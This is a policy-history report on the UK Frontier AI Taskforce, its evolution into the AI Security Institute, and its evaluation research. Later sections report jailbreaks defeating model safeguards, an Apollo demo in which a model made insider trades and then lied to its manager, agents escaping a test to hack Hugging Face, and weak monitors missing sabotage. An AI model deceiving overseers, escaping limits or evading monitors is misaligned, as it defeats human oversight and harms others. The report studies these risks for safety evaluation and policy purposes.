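# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce's research agenda on frontier AI risk

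## What the Taskforce was and how its purpose changed in 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team inside the British government that recruited AI researchers to test the most advanced AI models for dangers. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April 2023, when it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. On 2 November, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which still exists as the AI Security Institute.

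The first announcements of the Taskforce focused on giving Britain its own capability in AI models and getting AI into public services. Its purpose shifted to studying risk over a series of official public statements between March and November 2023.

The team was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry that was new in early 2023. Its chair from June was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report, but the usual Treasury controls applied to its spending. DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was accountable for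 that spending, and DSIT ministers answered to Parliament.

### Foundation models, frontier AI and evaluations

The Taskforce's two names refer to overlapping categories of AI. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of data, such as text, images, video or audio, and can be used for many different tasks. The government's usual examples in 2023 were the large language models behind ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The term applies to weak models as well as strong ones.

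The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the Bletchley summit, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model at the frontier one year may therefore be well behind it the next. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) noted that, as of October 2023, frontier AI consisted mainly of foundation models. Not all foundation models are frontier AI, however, because the category also includes older and smaller models.

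Even government documents differed on what "frontier AI" covered. The discussion paper excluded narrow systems, which do one kind of task, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A few days later, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that the term was contested and included narrow systems in the new institute's scope if they had a high potential for harm. That scope could therefore include a model that only designs proteins, which the discussion paper would have excluded.

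An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might measure how far a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, or try to get past the training that makes it refuse such requests. The department's evaluations gave information to the people deciding whether to release a model, but they were not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for release. AISI would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The department also acknowledged that tests might not find the limits of what a model can do.

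### From sovereign capability to safety research

The Taskforce's original purpose came from a worry about the UK falling behind. In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of experts that advised ministers, sent a memo calling for rapid action to build national capability in foundation models. A subgroup under Neil Lawrence followed with a briefing, the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). A DSIT official later said the council's advice had helped bring about the Taskforce.

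The UK government first announced a task force in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign, defence and security policy. The announcement appeared among plans for semiconductors and quantum technologies in a chapter on "strategic advantage". It cited the launch of ChatGPT and the announcement of Bard as the reason to act, and did not mention safety. The new body would bring together experts from government and industry, advise ministers directly and "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", meaning, roughly, a capability that the country would hold for itself. One of the Taskforce's first jobs would be to propose investments to advance British AI.

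Safety was part of the plan by 24 April, when the UK government published *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, but as a condition of building and adopting AI. The Taskforce was to spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. It would also help direct around £900 million that the government had already set aside for computing power. Much of the case for the plan was economic. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth, and a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. They modelled the Taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

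Safety was still an important part of the plan. In the same release, Donelan said that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in the safety and reliability of these systems, because the public and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. The Taskforce would work with the industry to make models safer and more reliable, but the plan did not include having civil servants examine companies' models to find out how dangerous they were.

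That changed on 18 June, when the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By then Sunak had committed Britain to hosting the first global summit on AI safety, and safety research would be "a key focus" for the Taskforce in the months before it. The team would study the risks and inform work on international safety and security standards. AI companies had also promised it early or priority access to their models. This was probably the most consequential item in the release, because outsiders can do only limited testing with ordinary customer access and cannot test unreleased models at all.

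The old purpose remained in the June announcement, mostly in the quotations from ministers. Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, spoke of using AI to deliver growth and of giving people and businesses trustworthy tools. Hogarth spoke only of safety, which he described as under-resourced while AI capabilities had accelerated. The announcement no longer used the word "sovereign" or mentioned the public-service pilots.

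Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, was an investor, which created conflicts of interest. He agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, and DSIT promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work developed. The House of Lords committee studying large language models repeatedly asked how the department managed these conflicts, and was still corresponding with the Permanent Secretary about them in late November.

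### The new name

Hogarth published the Taskforce's progress report on 7 September, eleven weeks into the job. According to the report, the Prime Minister had given the Taskforce the mission of building a group of researchers who could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The Taskforce was renamed that same day, and the report gave the scale of those risks as the reason, citing cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. It also argued that a neutral third party should develop the tests, since companies would otherwise be marking their own work.

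The appointments fitted the mission. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became director of the Taskforce. Three of the first seven advisory board members held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), brought technical expertise. Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit, was vice-chair. The seventh member was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, whom Hogarth wanted on the board to speak about uses of AI in everyday life.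 Her appointment is almost the only part of the report that reflects the April agenda, as the report contains nothing on procurement, pilots or British-built models.

Twelve days later, ministers gave Parliament their own reason for the new name in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). They said the government had renamed the Taskforce to acknowledge explicitly "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", including systems that could threaten public safety and global security. By this account, the Taskforce was already doing this work before its name changed. But the statement also restated that the £100 million was for helping the UK to adopt safe AI, and it gave the Taskforce's researchers and civil servants three tasks: to develop safety research, to "strengthen UK AI capability" and to deliver uses of frontier models in the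 public sector.

So in the same month, Hogarth said the Taskforce had one job and ministers said it had three. This is most likely because the formal remit had never shrunk, while the chair, the recruits and the approaching summit had all shifted its actual work towards risk. The older tasks also fitted the new name poorly, since a team that wants to spread AI through schools and hospitals can use any foundation model good enough for the purpose, including a cheap one. Frontier research concerns a handful of the most capable models, most of which American companies had built.

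### How large the change was

Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, raised the change with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, on 28 November 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said that the government's March white paper on AI regulation had stressed opportunity, and that the emphasis had moved to safety once the Taskforce was in place. Camrose replied that the choice between the two was a false one, because people will not adopt AI that they cannot trust. When Stowell asked whether he would at least accept that the emphasis had shifted, he said, "I do acknowledge that," and added that the white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety in its tone, though not in its content.

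This defence has some merit. The April announcement included the argument from trust, and Donelan (2023) repeated it on 2 November in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the same committee, writing that better safety would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in Britain. Adoption remained a government goal throughout the year.

The change in how the £100 million was described is harder to explain as a matter of tone. In April the money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement. By November the department was citing it as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. Accounts of the Taskforce's origins changed too. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the government had created it in April to build a team to evaluate the risks of frontier models. That fairly described Hogarth's work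 since the summer, but it does not match what ministers announced in April.

Meanwhile the first objective had stalled. Eight months after the Integrated Review Refresh, ministers had still not decided whether to develop a sovereign large language model. When Stowell asked about this, Camrose said the government saw the advantages in principle and was waiting for evidence on whether to have its own model or use other people's.

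### The split of November 2023

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October. Four days later Hogarth (2023) wrote in a second progress report that the Taskforce had tripled its research capacity and now had 11 partner organisations. On 2 November the UK government confirmed in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the Taskforce would become the institute and would test new frontier models before and after their release.

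AISI's founding document divided the Taskforce's work within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI, itself part of DSIT, took over the safety research and evaluations. The department's policy teams kept what DSIT called "the other core parts of the Taskforce's mission", which were finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capability. The wording confirms that these had been official tasks of the Taskforce to the end, though they figured little in Hogarth's reports.

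Nearly everything Hogarth had assembled went to AISI. The research team became its core, the advisory board moved across, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. AISI was to run evaluations, conduct research and, through voluntary arrangements, pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It was not a regulator and would not set the government's rules for AI.

The department also promised AISI the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that it could show a continuing need. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, thought this came to £100 million a year. Camrose put it at about £65 million a year, or £400 million in all, and said that most of it would be spent on people and the rest on computing power and secure premises.

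### AISI in late 2026

The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, redistributed DSIT's functions among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, so safety testing and adoption still share a department. The same reorganisation created a new "AI Taskforce", separate from the 2023 body, to drive overall strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for growth and public services. This brief is closer to the April 2023 announcement than to the work Hogarth's team went on to do.

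The AI Security Institute (AISI) now says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It tests leading models before and after release and researches ways to reduce the risks. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and Hogarth still chairs it. In November 2026, Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. AISI is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

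## The argument for technical expertise inside government

Ian Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee on 12 September 2023 that the Taskforce's "core objective is state capacity". Here, state capacity meant the government's ability to examine frontier models itself, with its own staff, computers and access to the models.

Hogarth compared AI with IVF. Twelve years passed between the first successful treatment in 1978 and the British law of 1990 that regulated it, and he thought the country had managed well partly because universities and the public sector already understood the technology. AI had developed differently. Researchers such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had left academia and used start-ups to gather the money and computing power that large models need. Hogarth and his department drew roughly this argument from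 that history:

1. Private companies build the most capable models, so they define the frontier.
2. Those companies test their own models, to no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results.
3. Some tests require secret national security knowledge, which only governments have.
4. Ministers cannot make good policy for a technology they do not understand.
5. The state therefore needs evaluators of its own.

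### Independent testers and government testers

Hogarth's argument against companies testing their own models supports independent testing, which a university or charity could do as well as a ministry. His example was the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI summarised its safety tests and explained why it thought the model fit for release. He called it "a really earnest effort", so his complaint was about OpenAI testing its own model and not about its honesty. The Frontier AI Taskforce noted in its first progress report that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their models could replicate and adapt without human help.

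National security is a better reason for having a government tester. Judging whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen is dangerous requires knowing what dangerous advice looks like, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. Donelan added that such tests could have legal ramifications for private actors, presumably because some of the material is illegal to produce or hold. The argument doesn't apply to tests for biased advice, for example. Even on biological risk, the Taskforce worked with outside specialists, so "only governments" was too strong. Governments need to control the secret information, but others can do some of the testing.

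The point about ministers' understanding supports employing experts who can read evaluations and judge their worth, though not necessarily run them. Hogarth replied that these skills are hard to separate. He told the Lords that to assess a model's risk to cybersecurity, the government needed people who knew how to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples) to find the limits of their abilities.

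The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also wanted evaluations that were publicly accountable and "independent of commercial pressures". A government tester has an advantage here over a firm that relies on AI companies for fees. But the department also wanted Britain to attract AI companies and adopt their products, so its testers were less neutral than Hogarth's language suggested.

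### Counting years of experience

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. He had sounded more relaxed a week earlier in TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023), where he said that lower salaries had not dissuaded many formidable researchers. By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce was calling recruitment its hardest challenge so far.

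The Taskforce tracked its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. AISI kept using this measure, as Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute*.

| Date | Combined years | Researchers | Average years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | just over 50 | 10 | about 5 |
| October 2023 | 150 | no published figure | unknown |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 | about 7 |

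The rise from 3 to 50 years of experience took eleven weeks and came mostly from hiring nine more people, who also had somewhat more experience than Rajkumar. At five years each, the October total of 150 years would require 30 researchers, but AISI had only 23 three months later. If the totals and headcounts cover the same people, some of the autumn growth must have come from hiring more senior researchers.

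Adding up years of experience counts one professor with 15 years as equal to five researchers with three years each, although the five could run more tests. The Taskforce gave no breakdown of full-time and part-time staff, although its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his Oxford post. Experience in biosecurity or intelligence work did not count. The measure also did not reflect turnover. By February 2024, David Krueger, an early recruit from Cambridge, was returning to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had announced in October, was moving to a looser collaboration.

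It also measured what went into the Taskforce, and Hogarth had a different idea of success. He told the Lords he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. Still, the team was only a few months old and had few results to count, and the figures do show that a government could hire these people quickly.

### The pitch to recruits

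Hogarth wrote the progress reports partly to recruit staff, and included links to application forms. In the first, he wrote "We need more Nitarshans!" and praised the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, for his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the American officer who ran the Manhattan Project. He opened the second with a list of achievements and explained that effective start-ups send regular updates to investors. He also told researchers that the government could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission".

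The phrase "a start-up inside government" addressed an obvious worry among recruits that the civil service would be too slow. Hogarth also responded to critics by name. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in May 2023 that no one in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this "cannot be true" if society was to cope with the rate of progress. His reply gave a reason to want expertise in government, and he offered the 50 years of experience as evidence that it was arriving. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the public sector lacked the will to lead on innovation, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had "an abundance of will".

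His most memorable phrase, about companies "marking their own homework", was slightly misleading because the Taskforce, unlike a teacher, could not demand to see the companies' work or fail it.

### Computing power and partners

AI companies had far more computing power than universities or governments, a gap that the Taskforce called the "compute divide". Its researchers started out with help from the data science team at 10 Downing Street. For larger experiments, the Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models). Planned uses included fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Bristol had not yet built the machine when the Bletchley summit opened, but AISI was to get priority access to it.

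Hogarth did not intend to build a British rival to GPT-4. He told TIME that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, which would have used most of the Taskforce's initial budget of about $126 million, and that safety research was much cheaper. A supercomputer could help his team study models that anyone can download, but it was less useful for closed models, because companies keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private.

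The Taskforce's 11 partners in October 2023 covered several fields:

- ARC Evals, Apollo Research and Redwood Research worked on the safety of advanced models, including whether they might deceive people or escape control.
- Trail of Bits specialised in cybersecurity and Gryphon Scientific in biosecurity, while RAND, a non-profit research organisation, also contributed to the work on frontier risks.
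- The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to help design social evaluations.
- The Center for AI Safety was to involve the wider scientific community, and OpenMined built software for giving researchers controlled access to models.
- Faculty and Advai were British AI companies.

AISI had more than 20 partners by February 2024, so much of its "in-house" capacity was external. This was sensible for a team with ten researchers and a summit to prepare for, and someone in government still had to choose the partners and connect their work with secret information. But it also meant that many of the experts could leave to work for somebody else.

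### Objections from the Lords hearing

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former member of the AI Council, supported the Taskforce but said he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about a lack of expertise in government. He had been working with government for seven years. Public money was already funding two £30 million research hubs, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and one on responsible AI. He thought £100 million over five years was getting a lot of attention when UKRI, the national research funder, had a budget of around £7 billion a year.

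Hogarth was counting frontier researchers on DSIT's staff, while Lawrence was counting everyone in Britain whom the government could call on. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, partly supported Hogarth. She said that most cutting-edge work now happened in industrial laboratories and that government could not tackle it in the way it always had. She also knew from working in a government department how hard it was to find people who understood the subject. Both sides seem partly right. Few academics had worked on models as large as GPT-4, but the Taskforce recruited Gal and Krueger from the universities Lawrence was talking about.

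Lawrence's other objection came from research on how organisations absorb outside ideas. A central group takes in deep technical knowledge quickly but "really struggles" to pass it on to the rest of the organisation. The alternative, which he had seen at Amazon, is to put experts in the teams that have a problem to solve. He also asked why the security work did not belong in the Ministry of Defence, since the Pentagon was running a similar task force.

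The worry about central teams matters more for improving call centres and hospitals, which requires people in every department, than for testing models and briefing ministers, which a small group can do without them. The Taskforce was officially responsible for both, but the split of November 2023 left the research team with testing and briefing, the work that suits a central group best.

Baroness Harding thought Hogarth was building "a single-discipline task force". She said that great innovations happen where disciplines meet, and she struggled to see how AI researchers alone could build guardrails. Hogarth replied that, as a first step, he was already bringing together AI researchers and national security experts, two groups that had barely been in contact before. He said he had learned from building start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to do nothing, and that the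 summit was seven weeks away.

That was a fair defence of the timing, but it added only one discipline. Later appointments suggest that Hogarth partly accepted her point. Chowdhury joined in October to work on the social effects of AI, and in February 2024 AISI appointed Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its research on societal impacts.

### Access without power

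The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that hiring evaluators enables the government to evaluate models, since they also need access to those models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised access in June 2023, which the Taskforce's September report described as a commitment to "deep model access". When TIME asked what access the government had secured, Hogarth declined to give details. On 30 October the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure it, and on 2 November DSIT wrote only that it would seek the same access for AISI.

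The main public commitment came at Bletchley, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on behalf of ten countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. But the statement contained no deadline, penalty or duty to hand over a model. It also gave governments a role in securing outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", which was awkward for Britain because American companies had developed most of them.

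Even so, the voluntary approach produced results faster than a law could have. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that AISI had begun testing companies' models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among the outside bodies it had worked with, and wrote that third-party assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

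The drawback became plain in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. AISI had no power to insist. In a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), Chris Elmore told MPs on behalf of the Foreign Office that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. Both accounts can be true, because a voluntary scheme can cover most important models while a developer withholds one.

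In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked ministers in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or they were considering statutory requirements. Her letter also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, formerly vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency.

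Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed mandatory testing before release among the questions the committee might ask the companies. In early December, Britain still had no law requiring such testing. Elmore answered by pointing instead to international guardrails and technical standards.

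Compulsory testing before release might not be enough either. Apollo Research, a former Taskforce partner, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot see.

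### Evaluators inside the companies

As a remedy, Apollo proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies with the access of an employee. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, the non-profit that was called ARC Evals when it worked with the Taskforce. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

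In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the pilots are narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed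 the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but agreed that they fell short of the promise.

Embedded evaluators can see things that a government tester with early access to a model cannot, such as how training went and who approved a decision. They may also have more money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years, while AISI's current budget would come to £330 million over the same period. Faculty, now part of Accenture, will lead the Anthropic and Accenture work. Three of the Taskforce's 11 original partners from 2023 (Faculty, METR and Apollo) now evaluate models from inside the companies.

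Private evaluators are less independent than government ones, because the company they evaluate chooses them and agrees the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Private evaluators' access also does not give ministers or MPs the understanding that Hogarth wanted the state to have.

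A dispute over METR's work at Anthropic shows the problem. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Commons business committee asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

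The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but did not accept that it had good reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

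## The four risk areas and the research shown at Bletchley Park

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce named the four risks its researchers would present there: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The team would give 10-minute demonstrations on the first day. Hogarth expected them to be "the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risks" that any government had yet given.

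AISI was more modest about the research when it published summaries in February 2024, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It wrote that the aim was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience what current systems could do and what the next ones might do. AISI credited itself with work that the Taskforce and its partners had done before the summit. It described the work on societal harm and loss of control as summit demonstrations, but the misuse studies only as research done beforehand, so some of the misuse results may not have been shown at Bletchley.

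### Misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or a biological attack. The research focused on novices, because a model that can guide a beginner through an attack increases the number of people who can carry one out. Researchers call the extra ability a model gives someone "uplift" and measure it against what people can do with existing tools such as web search.

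Trail of Bits, the Taskforce's cybersecurity partner, divided a cyberattack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out of a network. It scored large language models on each task by comparing them with experts. AISI concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" on which the models available at the time could make a novice faster or more capable.

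The study barely supported even this cautious conclusion, because the scores relied on cyber experts' judgement and nobody measured what people could do without a model. A model that does a task half as well as an expert helps a novice a lot if they would otherwise be stuck, but not at all if they could find the same help with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

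AISI compared the information users got from models with what they got from web search. In many cases it was broadly the same, though the models were sometimes faster. For some purposes the models could coach users and troubleshoot their problems, which might give them an advantage over web search. But they were frequently wrong, so they could leave a novice worse off. AISI described its misuse findings as "quantitative evidence" but published no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how often the coaching outweighed the errors.

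With Faculty, the researchers also tested safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Simple prompting got past them immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and people with fairly little skill could use them. Some harmful requests did not trigger the safeguards at all. This result is better supported than the other two because a single success proves that a safeguard can fail, though not that the answers would have helped anyone do harm. AISI found much the same when it tested publicly available models in April 2024, and reported in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that even basic "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around safeguards) worked.

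AISI has since run the kind of comparison that the Trail of Bits study lacked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems, described a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people using a frontier model as for people using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI did not give the success rates, but if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the odds ratio would imply that about 54 percent of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

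A written plan may not work in practice, but AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written plans were feasible. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, although this may be partly because abler or keener people ask more questions. Later results also support the early finding about coaching. A model first beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts, who had averaged 44 percent.

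Models made similar progress in cybersecurity. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9 percent of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later the best models completed half of them, and one had completed some tasks that normally require ten years' experience. Models still struggled with attacks that required many steps in a row. AISI reported results for the first three stages of a nine-stage simulated network. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what models can do now.

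Safeguards improved unevenly over the same period. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on every system they tested, but the expert time they needed to do so for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards against other harmful requests were often much easier to get past, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals. More capable models were barely more resistant to attack than weaker ones. AISI thought differences in resistance came mostly from how much effort companies put into their defences.

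### Societal harm

Societal harm is harm to people or institutions from the wide use of AI, such as biased advice or a loss of trust in information. It can happen without anyone intending it. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could affect millions of people, far more than the same bias in a single adviser.

The researchers began by repeating a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that image generators produce stereotyped pictures when a prompt mentions a personal trait, and sometimes exaggerate real differences between groups. The team used the same prompts on newer and more varied models and kept the first 12 images from each, so they could not pick out the worst examples. The pictures had improved in quality, but the bias remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces. Twelve images per model is a small sample, and AISI published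 no overall rates, so the exercise did not measure the size of the problem.

The other study was about careers advice. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played a friend who had got to know the teenager over time, as some apps do, and recommended a career. The researchers chose careers advice because bias in it could plausibly affect what someone earns.

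One of the profiles was a teenager who liked French and History:

| Parents | Model recommended diplomat | Model recommended historian |
|---|---|---|
| More affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

This was probably the best-designed experiment in the set, because the researchers changed one fact about the teenager and could attribute the difference in advice to it. But AISI published figures from one model for only this example, which it may well have chosen because it was striking. It gave no average across the profiles and no numbers for the effect of sex. It also didn't compare the model with human careers advisers, who may have the same prejudice, or show whether teenagers would follow the advice. AISI acknowledged some of these limitations by promising to base later tests on more realistic user behaviour.

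Its later societal research mostly covered other topics. The trends report covered political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in finance. It did not revisit careers advice or image generators, so there is no later figure to compare with the 93 and 13 percent.

AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had researched election topics with a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, chatbots and ordinary web searches both led people to believe more true political claims and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. But larger models were better at changing people's political attitudes in conversation, and training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to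 make them less accurate.

These findings are compatible, since looking up a policy is different from talking to a model set up to change one's mind. They suggest that the danger depends a good deal on who sets up the chatbot and why. AISI also noted that other studies had found larger effects on belief in misinformation than its own had.

The evidence on emotional dependence is more preliminary. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. When a companion chatbot service went down, hourly posts in its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times the normal number, and many users described anxiety or disrupted sleep. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached users, so the posts are weak evidence of how common such dependence is.

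### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. The Taskforce's demonstrations were about AI agents, which plan and act with little human input, using tools such as a web browser.

For one demonstration, METR's researchers told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. The agent planned a phishing scam itself. In one attempt, it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but then got stuck setting up an account to send it from. AISI said that agents at the time regularly got stuck and did not perform well enough to fool people. The demonstration was also an odd fit for this risk area, because the agent was following a person's instructions. It was evidence of growing autonomy, and arguably of misuse.

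For its demonstration, Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio in a text-only simulation. The model knew that insider trading was illegal. One simulated employee warned that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about an upcoming merger. The model bought shares based on the tip 70 percent of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it.

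The result attracted interest because nobody had told the model to break the law or lie. But Apollo had designed the scenario to encourage both, and the 70 percent applies only to that scenario. AISI stressed that this was a single example and drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur in real use. In a simple experiment by Redwood Research, a weaker model checking a stronger model's work often missed flaws that the stronger one had planted.

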